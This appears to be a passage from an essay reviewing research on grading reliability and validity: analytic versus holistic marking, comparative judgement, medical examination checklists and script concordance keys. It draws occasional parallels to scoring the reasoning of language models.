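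Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each teacher used every grade as often as before but assigned them without reading the work. The reported kappas are .60 for the analytic group and .41 for the holistic group, which imply chance agreement of roughly 15 and 9 percent. So the analytic teachers achieved 60 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

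This form of kappa treats a disagreement of one grade the same as a larger one. When Jönsson and Balan counted neighbouring grades as agreement, the figures were 94 and 90 percent, and both groups put the pupils in almost the same order. Most of the difference between the groups was therefore about which side of a grade boundary a pupil fell on.

"Analytic" here meant a grade for each piece of work, not a score on each criterion as in a rubric. The analytic teachers also had a term to get to know the pupils' writing. The statistics are also weak. There were only four pupils, the significance test compares pairs of teachers although each teacher belongs to a dozen pairs, and the paper reports 91 pairs in the analytic group, which is the number for 14 teachers (13 would make 78).

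In a larger experiment, *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) randomly assigned 74 teachers of English or mathematics to analytic or holistic grading, and again those who graded analytically agreed more. The effect was statistically significant in English and weaker in mathematics. When the teachers justified their grades, the holistic group referred more often to criteria, while the analytic group often cited grade levels without naming any criterion. This suggests that the extra agreement may have come from teachers averaging their four letter grades. Two teachers who both do this will agree more often, even if neither has noticed anything new in the writing.

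Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, got the opposite result at a university in Istanbul. Thirty-one teachers, most of them new to the job, scored 344 student essays, with two teachers to each essay. The analytic raters gave one to three points on each of eight criteria, including the introduction, the thesis and the transitions. The holistic raters gave one mark out of 24 for their general impression, without a written rubric. Scores correlated at .775 between two holistic raters, .683 between two analytic raters, and .602 between one rater of each kind.

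The Turkish evidence against analytic scoring is weak. None of the raters had been trained to score essays, so the analytic group was using an unfamiliar instrument. The two conditions also used different essays, 64 for holistic scoring and 138 for analytic. With samples of that size, a gap as large as the one between .775 and .683 would arise by chance about one time in five. If both formats measured the same quality with the reliabilities above, mixed pairs should correlate at about .73. Their lower correlation suggests that raters rewarded partly different things under the two formats, although the different essays could also explain it.

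### Counting agreement on the parts or on the total

*Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (Klein et al., 1998), an American study, compared the two methods on pupils' answers to hands-on science tasks. Analytic scoring took much longer and produced closer agreement between readers. But when the researchers averaged the scores over all the questions in a task, a pupil's holistic score was just as reliable as the analytic one. This is probably because pupils also do better on some questions than on others, and no scoring format can reduce that variation.

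Klein and colleagues also asked whether the two formats would rank pupils alike if readers made no errors. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. On the science tasks the corrected correlation was very high, so the slower method was mostly measuring the same thing as the faster one. In the Turkish data the same correction gives .602/√(.775 × .683), or about .83.

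The choice of statistic can favour either format. Suppose two geriatricians mark each of the four steps in the surgical advice as sound or unsound, and agree on any one step 80 percent of the time. If their disagreements are independent and go either way equally often, they will give the same total to only 49 percent of answers. A researcher could therefore report either 80 percent agreement per step or 49 percent exact agreement on the total.

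In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) used six groups of 40 raters at the testing company Pearson to score 2,000 essays by American seventh-graders. Four groups each scored one quality (development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions such as spelling), a fifth scored all four, and a sixth gave a holistic score. Every scale ran from 0 to 3. Exact agreement between two raters was modestly higher for the part scores, at 54 to 61 percent, than for the holistic scores, at 52 percent. Two raters' scores for the same part correlated at only about .5. If four raters scored one part each and four others did the same, the two totals would correlate at about .78, assuming that the raters' errors are independent. That gain comes from using four raters per essay, and using four holistic raters would also raise the correlation.

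The studies differed in rater training and number of criteria as well as in their statistics. Lai's raters had to match the experts' scores on at least 80 percent of the essays in two of three test sets before they could begin, while Çetin's began untrained. The number of criteria ranged from four at Pearson to eight in Istanbul, and each added criterion gives an untrained rater another chance to misread the scale.

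Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic and backed by examples or training. But Jönsson and Balan note that most of the assessments in that review fell short of acceptable reliability. They also cite a later review by Brookhart and Chen, who found that rubrics can give reliable results when the criteria are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained. A 2018 review by Brookhart found neither analytic nor holistic rubrics better for reliability, validity or learning.

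The purpose of the scores also matters. In *Alternative approaches to scoring* (Waltman, Kahn and Koency, 1998), raters scored six middle-school science tasks by two methods and overwhelmingly preferred the more analytic one for informing teaching. The two methods were not equally suitable for decisions about individual pupils or groups, so the raters' preference does not show which method is better for those decisions.

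### What a holistic mark rewards

Defenders of holistic marking, notably the Australian researcher Royce Sadler, argue that criteria interact in ways a weighted sum cannot capture. For example, markers may excuse limited reading if the argument is brilliant, but not if it is only competent. If they are right, no set of fixed weights should reproduce holistic marks, and the weights staff write down may not match how they mark.

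In a year when a science department at the University of Nottingham was changing its marking, markers gave each exam essay an overall percentage, as before, and also recorded a level from Fail to Excellent on each criterion of a new rubric. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) analyses 3,436 of these essays from second- and third-year students. The researchers predicted the overall mark from the criteria with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts the essays by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the coverage of the literature was at least Good. A criterion counts as important if splitting the essays by it greatly reduces the error in the predicted mark.

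Three staff members had written down in advance how much they thought each criterion should count. They ranked critical thinking first and expected it to count for more in the third year. In the actual marks, explaining concepts and covering the relevant literature mattered most, and critical thinking ranked lower. The order was much the same in both years. A simplified tree for the third-year essays did not use critical reflection at all.

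The markers may not have undervalued critical thinking, because a criterion on which students differ little cannot predict their marks well, however much the markers care about it. Several pairs of criteria also correlated above .7, so the program could predict from either one in a pair and may give too much weight to the wrong one. The same person usually gave the overall mark and the levels, and may have adjusted one to fit the other. Each essay also had only one marker, so agreement between markers cannot be measured.

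Still, given this mismatch, a reward weighted by a department's stated priorities may reflect an ideal that its markers never followed. The department later replaced holistic marking with a formula, and its markers trusted the change because the analysis had shown the weights they were already using.

### Scoring the whole first

When one person gives both holistic and analytic scores, either could influence the other. Singer and LeMahieu (2011) studied this in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, using 257 papers by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Teachers scored every paper on a six-point scale under four conditions: the whole first and then six parts, the parts first and then the whole, the whole alone, and the parts alone.

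| Average score | Parts first | Whole first | One format alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

When teachers gave the holistic score first, its average was almost the same as when they gave no other score. Scoring the individual criteria first raised the average holistic score by about 0.2. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that a teacher who scores a paper criterion by criterion looks for evidence of achievement on each one, and that this evidence adds up. Conventions did not show the effect, they argue, because scoring them mostly means spotting errors. They recommend giving the holistic score first.

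The part scores cast doubt on that explanation. Teachers who scored the parts first gave ideas an average of 3.22, while teachers who scored only the parts gave 2.88. Neither group had given a holistic score beforehand, so the order of scoring cannot account for the difference. Only six teachers worked in the parts-first condition, and they may have been lenient on everything that called for interpretation. The significance tests treat papers as the units of analysis, so they do not account for chance in which six teachers were in that condition.

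Teachers who scored the whole paper first gave the parts nearly the same average scores as teachers who scored only the parts. This is mildly reassuring, but averages can stay the same while the scores within each paper move closer together. One teacher who scored the whole first said she had to remind herself that her scores "did not have to match". A reward model that sees a finished answer before scoring its steps could also tend to give the steps similar scores, and comparing the spread of scores within each answer would help detect this.

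An assessor's overall impression can also influence itemized marking in mathematics. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren identify conflict between a marking scheme's total and the assessor's overall view of the answer as one of the main sources of disagreement between assessors. An assessor who thinks the total is unfair can go back and look for another mark to award. In their checkbox method, the assessor ticks ready-made comments. Moons and Vandervieren compare marking with the resulting grade visible and with it hidden.

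### Choosing the better of two

A third format, comparative judgement, replaces rating scales with choices between pairs of works. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927. A judge sees two works and says only which is better, so the judge's severity does not affect the result. After several judges have made many such choices, a statistical model places all the works on one scale, commonly with the same formula for preferences that Jia and colleagues use.

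The usual measure of reliability here is scale separation reliability. If *V* is the variance of the works' estimated positions and *E* is the average squared standard error of those estimates, it equals

$$\frac{V-E}{V}$$

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per work, while .90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison is simpler than filling in a rubric, but judges must make many of them to score a work reliably.

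To save effort, some systems use adaptive pairing, which matches works whose current quality estimates are close, because comparing near equals is more informative than comparing works when the winner is obvious. Reported reliabilities for adaptive systems often exceed .90, but Bramley and Vitello found in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in adaptive comparative judgement* (2019) that adaptive pairing itself inflates the coefficient.

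If judges tossed a coin for every pair, a work that won its first comparisons by luck would then be paired with other lucky winners. If it won again, the model would raise its estimate as if it had beaten strong opponents. The estimates would spread apart without becoming more accurate, so *V* would grow faster than *E* and the coefficient would rise. Pairing works at random avoids this problem, as does correlating the results of two separate panels that judge the same works.

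In a related procedure, raters compare each text with a fixed set of benchmark texts of known standing. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* reports that such ratings of older primary pupils' writing vary less between raters and between tasks, and that they converge with both holistic and analytic scores. Like comparative judgement, though, the method ranks whole works, so ranking one piece of surgical advice above another would not show which step made the difference.

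### Separate information and scores under pressure

Agreement between graders cannot show that the parts of an analytic score measure different things. Two raters could agree perfectly on six criteria even if they gave each paper the same score on all six. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, found something close to this in a revised version of the system that Singer and LeMahieu used. In 498 papers, a single underlying factor explained about 88 percent of the variance in the six part scores, and no second factor stood out. The study's design somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because the project had chosen papers on which earlier raters agreed about nearly every score, and each rater scored all the parts. Bang defends keeping the six scores as a guide for teaching, but they can serve that purpose only if the differences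 between them are real.

Lai and colleagues could test this more directly, because some of their raters scored only one part. When different people scored the parts, the correlations between parts ranged from .42 to .63. When the same people scored all four, every one of these correlations was higher, by .12 to .17, which the researchers attribute to a halo effect. (They did not assign raters to groups at random, although agreement rates in the groups were similar.)

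Separate raters reduce the overlap but don't remove it. With their scores, the earlier formula gives a reliability of about .46 for the difference between development and conventions. For the difference between organisation and voice it gives about .06, so a pupil learns almost nothing from scoring higher on one than the other. Lai and colleagues conclude that the essays support two distinct scores at best, one for conventions and one for everything else. Conventions are also the part of writing with the clearest external standard.

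These comparisons also did not test what happens when writers try to raise their scores. None of them had writers revise their work in response to a score and resubmit it to see whether the mark still reflected its quality. The Nottingham students had the rubric from the start of the year, but the department had not published any weights. If the students had learned that coverage of the literature earned more marks than criticism, some might have read more widely and others might have added references they had not read. Both groups could have gained marks on the same criterion, and two markers might have agreed perfectly on each student's score.

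## Medical examinations: do checklists of steps recognise expertise?

Two examiners can agree perfectly about a score that measures the wrong thing, so medical educators have often used another check, the known-groups design. They give the same test to people who ought to differ in ability, such as students and experienced doctors, and compare the scores. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) explains that if experts really are better at solving medical problems, they should score higher on a test of medical problem-solving.

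Comparing experts' scores with novices' requires no answer key for the steps, so it is an attractive way to check a test where there is no ground truth. It requires an independent reason to think the experts are better. A failure is more informative than a pass. If experts score lower than novices, something is wrong with either the test or the assumption about the experts, whereas higher scores may only reflect something else that comes with experience, such as a confident manner.

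### Written simulations that paid for each choice

The simulated cases called patient management problems date from the 1960s. The candidate read about a patient and chose which tests to order and which treatments to give, and each choice earned or lost points. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, describe the version that the American Board of Internal Medicine gave to 7,000 to 8,000 doctors a year. Each case had 30 to 60 options, which a committee sorted into six categories, typically with these points:

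| Committee's view of the option | Points |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | 10 |
| Indicated, not essential | 5 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Not indicated, harmless | −2 |
| Not indicated, costly or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated, dangerous | −12 |

Suppose a case has four essential options and eight that are indicated but not essential. An experienced doctor who chooses the four and two of the eight scores 50. A student who chooses all twelve and adds three needless but harmless tests scores 74. Guessing pays too. If a candidate thinks a test has probability *p* of being indicated and is otherwise a harmless waste, choosing it raises the expected score whenever

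$$5p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, } p > \tfrac{2}{7}$$

A test with a one-in-three chance of being useful is therefore worth ordering, at least for the marks.

Under this kind of scoring, final-year students and doctors in their first two years after graduation generally outscored practising physicians. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten count this as evidence against the validity of the format.

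Norcini and colleagues found that the scores did separate strong candidates from weak ones. Candidates in the high group had graduated from American or Canadian medical schools, trained in one of 35 admired hospital programmes and earned a "superior" rating from their programme directors. Those in the low group had graduated abroad, trained elsewhere and earned no more than "satisfactory". The high group outscored the low group on the patient management problems by about as much as on two of the three kinds of multiple-choice question in the same examination.

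These findings are compatible. All the doctors in Norcini's comparison were taking the examination for the first time after residency, so the two groups had probably learned to be about equally thorough. A comparison of students with practising physicians also includes people who have stopped asking questions they don't need. A score can therefore rank doctors correctly within one career stage but rank the stages in the wrong order.

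The cases were also less reliable than multiple-choice questions. The Board's 12 to 16 cases took between four and a half and six hours and had a reliability of .72 to .75. For four hours of testing, the estimate was .63 to .70, compared with .85 to .88 for multiple-choice questions. Adding the cases to the multiple-choice papers did not make the overall score more reliable. After correction for measurement error, the two formats correlated at .86 to .93, so the Board learned little from hours of scored choices that it had not already learned from the quicker questions. More realism did not help much either. In *An evaluation of a computer simulation in the assessment of physician competence* (Norcini, Meskauskas and colleagues, 1986), physicians typed questions to a computer that played the patient. The simulation was as valid as the two written formats, but multiple choice was still the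 most reliable.

By then the argument for patient management problems was weak. Each case took too long, the scoring could favour students over practising doctors, and the experts who set the points often disagreed about the best route through a case.

### Hodges and the two psychiatric interviews

The step-by-step method also spread to live encounters, through the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through timed stations and carry out a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may use a binary checklist, marking each action as done or not done, or give a global rating, which is a score for the overall performance.

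In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) applied the known-groups design to both kinds of score. They compared 14 clerks (medical students on clinical placements), 14 residents (doctors in postgraduate training) and 14 experienced family physicians. Each participant conducted two 15-minute interviews on psychiatric problems. The family physicians scored best on the global ratings and worst on the binary checklists.

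The study was small, with two stations and 14 people per group, and its experts were family physicians, not psychiatrists. Examiners may also give a high global rating to anyone with the manner of an experienced doctor. But that halo effect should have raised the physicians' checklist scores too, and those scores fell. The study is therefore better evidence against the checklists than for the global ratings.

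The usual explanation is that experts skip steps they do not need. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, suggest that checklists reward the thoroughness typical of how novices solve problems, whereas experts can be accurate without being thorough.

Skipping a question can be the right decision as well as the quicker one. Suppose treatment for depression is worth starting once a doctor is more than 80 percent sure of the diagnosis. One more question would double the odds of depression if the patient answers yes and halve them if she answers no. A student who is 75 percent sure (odds of 3 to 1) should ask it, because a yes would raise his confidence to 86 percent and he would treat. An experienced doctor who has learned more from the patient's first two answers may already be 95 percent sure (19 to 1). Even a no would leave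 her at 90 percent, so she would treat either way, and her time is better spent on something else. A checklist that includes the question would still give her one point less than the student for skipping it.

An earlier study, *Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981), compared students at several stages of training with a group of doctors, and also followed 22 students year by year into their first postgraduate year. Each participant examined a simulated patient, then watched a recording and recalled what they had been thinking. More advanced participants made better diagnoses and managed the patient better, but most measures of their reasoning process were unrelated to their level of education. The exception was a score for the content of their diagnostic hypotheses, so an observer who tracked the process without judging the ideas in it would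 have missed most of what training had added.

Even so, a missing tick is hard to interpret. The doctor may have had no need to ask, may have forgotten, or may have settled on a diagnosis too soon. Experienced doctors can be overconfident, and an examiner who is impressed by their confidence will not mark them down for it in a global rating.

### Studies that found less difference

If checklists generally penalized expertise, the effect should appear in larger examinations. Most of the other evidence is more favorable to checklists, although much of it addresses slightly different questions.

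Checklists and global ratings are harder to compare when the examiner who gives the global rating has just filled in the checklist, as is often the case. A study of 96 medical students, published three years before that of Hodges and colleagues, avoided this by using checklists for 39 of them and only a single global rating per station for the other 57. Agreement between examiners and consistency across the eight stations were the same for both formats, and scores from both correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. This is evidence that an unstructured judgement can be as reliable as a list of steps. The study does not show how either format treats experts, since all the candidates were students finishing their pre-clinical studies.

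*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) discusses a systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) of 45 studies. The review compared checklists with global scales that measured the same thing, and found stronger evidence for checklists than earlier work had suggested. It counted only binary lists as checklists, so this finding applies to the kind that Hodges and colleagues had criticised.

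Wood and Pugh tested the claim about expertise more directly. They noted that the belief that checklists are insensitive to expertise rested mainly on the two psychiatry stations, and they analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, scores rose with training equally on checklists and rating scales. Rating-scale scores rose while checklist scores did not at only one station. Wood and Pugh concluded that the format should depend on the purpose of the examination.

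Their result shows that checklists can sometimes detect growing skill. It is weaker evidence about whether checklists penalise experts for skipping steps, because fourth-year residents are still trainees. Residents may become more thorough for years before they learn which steps they can leave out, much as junior doctors did well on patient management problems that practising physicians did badly on. The remaining 13 stations showed neither pattern.

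A recent study from Rwanda favours global ratings, but on thinner evidence. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, analysed a final examination in which 36 medical students each completed 15 stations. Students' total checklist and global scores correlated at .924, but the correlation at individual stations varied widely, from .28 to .87 where it could be calculated. Six of the 540 performances failed on the global ratings and reportedly none on the checklists. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that global ratings detect weak performances that checklists miss.

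The study cannot show that those six performances deserved to fail, because the same examiner gave both scores, always completing the checklist first, and there was no group of known experts or known failures to compare. The lack of checklist failures is also puzzling. At one station the average was 76.0 percent with a standard deviation of 13.6, so if the scores were roughly normal, about seven students should have fallen below the pass mark of 64.4. Either the scores had an unusual distribution or the count of failures is wrong.

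### Objectivity and objectification

Checklists appeal partly because ticking a box seems to leave little room for opinion. In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguished objectivity, the goal of freeing a measurement from subjective influences, from objectification, a set of strategies for reducing measurement error. After reviewing studies that compared subjective methods with objectified ones, they concluded that objectified methods are not inherently more reliable. They also warned that these methods can trivialise what an examination measures and harm how students study.

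Dankbaar and colleagues found that overall ratings were more reliable than marks for individual decisions even in emergency care, where a checklist should work best. Doctors on the Dutch course they studied learn a standard sequence for treating seriously ill patients, beginning with the airway and breathing. Eight trained raters watched recordings of 22 residents and marked whether each critical decision was correct and whether it was timely. They also rated overall performance on a ten-point scale. The reliability of one rater's score was .30 for correctness, .39 for timeliness and .50 for overall performance. To reach .80, an examination would need 13 raters for correctness but four for overall performance.

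When the researchers asked the raters about this, they found that the raters disagreed about which items were relevant, probably because they came from different specialties. The checklist had moved the disagreement from the overall judgement to the individual items. A less damaging explanation for some of the gap is that the residents hardly differed, which lowers reliability even if raters make few mistakes. Residents on the two filmed cases had averaged 92 and 96 percent on the checklist when examiners marked them live.

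Disagreement between examiners is often a smaller problem than variation in a candidate's performance from case to case. Newble, who helped run a structured clinical examination at the University of Adelaide, reports that two raters' marks correlated at about 0.7, while scores at different stations correlated at only about 0.1. Medical educators call this variation case specificity: a candidate who handles chest pain well may handle a sick child badly. It limits what examiners can learn from marking one case in detail.

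Newble's figures show where extra examiners do the most good. Taking the correlations as those for single marks, about 0.1 of the variance comes from general competence, 0.6 from how the candidate handles a particular case and 0.3 from the rater. With 15 stations and one rater at each, the reliability of the total is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.6/15 + 0.3/15} = 0.63$$

Adding a second rater at every station raises the reliability to 0.67. Placing those 15 extra raters at new stations instead, one at each, raises it to 0.77. The number of marks is the same, but the total covers twice as many cases. Lengthening the checklists adds neither cases nor raters.

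This argument is about measuring a person's general competence. Looking at 30 other cases is not enough for a hospital to judge whether one piece of advice is sound, or for a developer to correct one step of a model's reasoning.

### Scoring the steps that matter

In 1992 the Medical Council of Canada introduced key features to replace patient management problems. Examiners still scored steps but no longer rewarded thoroughness. The Council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) describe a key feature as a critical step in resolving a problem, or one where candidates are likely to go wrong. Because examiners ignore routine steps, half a day has room for 30 to 40 cases instead of 10 to 12. If scores on any two cases correlate at 0.1, and a short case is as informative as a long one, reliability is 0.55 with 11 cases and 0.80 with 35.

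In one of the Council's examples, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has bled heavily without pain. The candidate earns one point for suspecting placenta praevia, in which the placenta lies low in the womb. Three more points depend on choices from a list of 16 actions. The candidate earns one each for ordering a pelvic ultrasound, for not performing a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding, and for not sending the woman home. Anyone who selects more than six actions loses all three points, so candidates can no longer gain points by ordering everything. But a candidate who selected nothing would still earn two points, for not performing the examination and not sending the woman home.

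Selecting and weighting steps can also change who passes. Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year examination at Leeds using simple weights. The original checklists had given more credit for important actions. The pass-or-fail decision changed for eight students, or 3 percent. If about a tenth of the year were near the pass mark, that was roughly 30 percent of the borderline group. Checklist scores were closer to the examiners' global grades with the original weights than with the simple ones.

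A checklist works best for a fixed procedure, where everyone should carry out each step whatever they have already found, and an observer can clearly see whether they did. For example, an expert has no better reason than a novice to skip checking a patient's identity before an operation, so a missing tick nearly always means an error. Even with a standard procedure, the raters must also accept that each item belongs on the list, as the Dutch emergency course shows.

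A binary checklist penalizes skill when the value of a step depends on what the doctor already knows. Most diagnostic questions are like this, but the same interview can also include steps that are needed whatever the doctor knows. A doctor assessing someone for severe depression should ask about suicidal thoughts however sure she is of the diagnosis, but she may need only some of the questions about sleep and appetite. The evidence for this distinction is indirect, because it comes from how experts reason and from the reversal at two psychiatry stations rather than from an experiment that scored experts separately on fixed and conditional steps.

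The order of questions also matters because a good second question depends on the first answer. Van der Vleuten, LaRochelle and colleagues point out in *Beyond standard checklist assessment* that an ordinary checklist does not record this order, and they propose scoring how coherently a candidate's questions follow one another. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes an American examination that gave partial credit for timing and sequence as well as for appropriate actions. Either method could still penalize an expert who takes a sensible route that the committee did not foresee.

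In the advice about the frail man with the bowel tumour, the geriatric assessment in step 2 suits a checklist, as long as the hospital's rule applies to every frail patient. The death rate in step 1 is less suited to one. If the man has already said that he would refuse any operation that might lead to him losing his home, an experienced geriatrician might leave the figure out, while a reward for completeness would encourage a model to include it. The omission is a fault if the figure could still change his decision, and a grader can judge that only by reading the rest of the case.

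## Scoring keys made from expert opinion: clinical uncertainty and moral dilemmas

Whether to excuse a doctor for leaving out a mortality figure is a matter of opinion, and equally experienced graders may disagree. A committee that writes a checklist settles such disagreements in advance, and the checklist doesn't record them. Around 2000, medical educators introduced a test that turns the disagreement into a scoring key, and moral philosophers have since written keys for the reasoning of language models. A computer can apply the medical key without error, and people agree fairly well when they apply the philosophers' keys, so the main doubts are about the keys themselves.

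### The script concordance test

The script concordance test takes its name from a theory about how doctors organise what they know. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a young woman with a painful one-sided headache, which brings to mind a doctor's "script" for migraine. The doctor then expects nausea and sensitivity to light, and a stiff neck would make the doctor reconsider. The test examines one such revision at a time.

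Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out the format. The candidate reads a short case that even experts could not settle with confidence, then a hypothesis or plan, then a new fact. She rates how the fact changes the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means that it makes no difference. A panel of experienced doctors has already answered the same questions, each working alone. If *n*ₐ of them chose rating *a*, and *n*ₘₐₓ chose the most popular rating, the credit for *a* is

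$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}$$

Suppose the case is the frail man of 86 with a bowel tumour. The candidate is considering an operation and then learns that the man's daughter will live with him for three months afterwards. Of ten experts, six think this makes the operation somewhat more advisable, one thinks much more advisable, and three think it changes nothing.

| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
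|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |

The experts themselves would average only 0.77 on this question, because four of them did not give the most popular answer. Even that average is inflated, since each expert's own answer helped to make the key. Marking each expert against the other nine lowers it to 0.70. In *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*, Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023) found a similar drop in a related test of professional judgement. Their 14 experts averaged 81.9 percent with their own answers in the key and 76.2 percent without. One expert, whom colleagues had recognised as an authority, scored only 52 percent against the others.

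A candidate who always guessed the most popular answer would score 100 percent and beat nearly every expert. Partial credit therefore does not preserve a range of views in training. A policy that answered the question about the daughter in the same proportions as the panel would score 0.77 on average, while one that answered +1 every time would score 1. Training would push the first policy towards the majority's answer, even though four in ten experts disagreed with it.

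The format also avoids having one step rest on an earlier mistaken one. Fournier and colleagues advise against following one case from diagnosis to treatment, because a candidate's answers would then depend on each other. Each question supplies both the hypothesis and the new fact, so the test cannot show whether the candidate would have thought of the hypothesis or looked for the fact, as Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 guide. A language model that writes its own argument has to think of the hypothesis and look for the fact itself.

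### How the panel shapes the key

Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panel members for an important examination and see little benefit beyond 20. They prefer doctors with broad experience to narrow specialists. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, measured how much the choice of panel matters. They gave 30 questions in cardiology and emergency medicine to 75 experts and 985 French medical students, and analysed the answers of 935 of the students. The experts were 31 residents and 44 doctors who had finished residency, 21 with less experience since then and 23 with more.

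With 20 experts in each panel, the students' median score was 69.1 on the residents' key, 67.1 on the less experienced doctors' key and 65.4 on the most experienced doctors' key. Peyrony and colleagues call these differences small and suggest that examiners could use less experienced panels. Individual scores changed more. Replacing the residents' key with the most experienced doctors' key changed most students' scores by between -11.5 and +4 points. Switching between the cardiologists' and emergency physicians' keys barely changed the average, but could raise or lower a student's score by eight to ten points.

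A panel whose members disagree more produces a more lenient key. If ten experts split four, four and two, their answers earn 1, 1 and 0.5, so a candidate has two ways to get full marks. The residents' key may have been more lenient for this reason, so the results do not necessarily show that experienced doctors know something that residents and students have yet to learn. The test was also short, and its internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, was only .43 to .53, so much of any one student's score was noise.

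A more worrying case comes from a test built at the University of Adelaide with panels from seven disciplines (Duggan and Charlin, 2012, *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning*). One question concerned a woman with a suspected blood clot in the lung whose chest X-ray showed areas of collapse. Candidates had to say whether the X-ray finding made a particular lung scan more or less useful. The experts split into two groups. On review, the examiners found that some experts did not know that the scan is less accurate when the X-ray shows this abnormality. A CT scan was the better choice at that hospital. The scoring key would have given up to 0.87 of a mark for unacceptable answers.

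The question had an answer, but some of the experts had not looked it up, so their split votes looked like an open dispute. The examiners could not tell this from the votes and found out only by checking the medical evidence. If most of the panel had shared the misunderstanding, their answers would have clustered around the wrong rating. The Adelaide examiners guarded against this by having a committee compare the most popular answers with current evidence before a question was used. But where such evidence exists, it makes a better scoring key than the votes do.

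Agreement with a panel can also change quickly. Meurant, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, tested 17 anaesthetists at a French hospital against a key from 13 geriatricians. The anaesthetists' average score rose from 45.8 to 59.5 after a geriatrician and a pharmacist taught them for an hour. Some of this gain is probably knowledge, because the session covered drug risks and the need for lower opioid doses in old age. Some may come from learning geriatricians' preferences or from seeing the same questions twice. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Meurant and colleagues state that the scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. A panel of 13 surgeons might have produced a different key for the case of the man with the tumour.

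### Scoring well without using the case

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argued that nobody should use this scoring method. They objected that the key contains logical inconsistencies. For example, if every expert chooses +1, a candidate who chooses +2 gets no credit, the same as one who chooses −2 and has the direction wrong. They also pointed out that reliability studies had mostly reported internal consistency and ignored how scores vary between panels, panel members and sittings.

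Their most damaging finding was that candidates could gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale. A rating of 0 has a neighbour on each side, so it earns partial credit on many questions whose most popular answer is −1 or +1. A rating of +2 has only one neighbour and is the most popular answer on fewer questions. Averaged across all the questions on a 2012 Australian examination, an answer of 0 earned 0.51 of a mark and an answer of +2 earned 0.13.

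Lineberry and colleagues rescored an earlier test as if every candidate had moved each extreme answer one point towards the middle. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018) report in *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* that this raised the average score from 49.5 to 69.2 percent. A candidate who answered 0 to every question would have scored 57.6 percent, eight points above the original average.

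Supporters of the test replied that its panel had only eight members. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Answering 0 to every question now scored 52 or 53 percent, below the real candidates' averages of 59 to 68 but far above the 36 to 43 percent from random guessing. On the radiation oncology test, it also matched the medical students, who averaged 51.6 percent. The researchers found no sign that real candidates used this strategy, but they accepted that it threatened the test's validity.

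One remedy is to remove most questions whose most popular answer is 0. In the radiation oncology test, keeping such questions below 7 percent of the total lowered the score for answering 0 throughout to two standard deviations below the average. But recognising that a fact is irrelevant is a clinical skill, and the shortened test would hardly examine it. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, adds that students would soon notice that 0 rarely scores well and would start avoiding it.

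Wan and colleagues instead chose questions so that the most popular answer was −2 or +2 on about half of them. Before the change, softening extreme answers would have raised the weakest tenth of third-year students from 50.2 to 55.6 percent, but would not have helped the fourth-years. Afterwards, the same tactic lowered scores from 57.4 to 46.7 percent, and answering 0 to every question scored only 23.9 percent. This is good evidence that carefully selecting questions can defeat a fixed strategy. However, Fournier and colleagues observe that questions on which most experts choose an extreme rating often have clear answers. A balanced test may therefore be harder to game partly because it contains less of the uncertainty it was meant to test.

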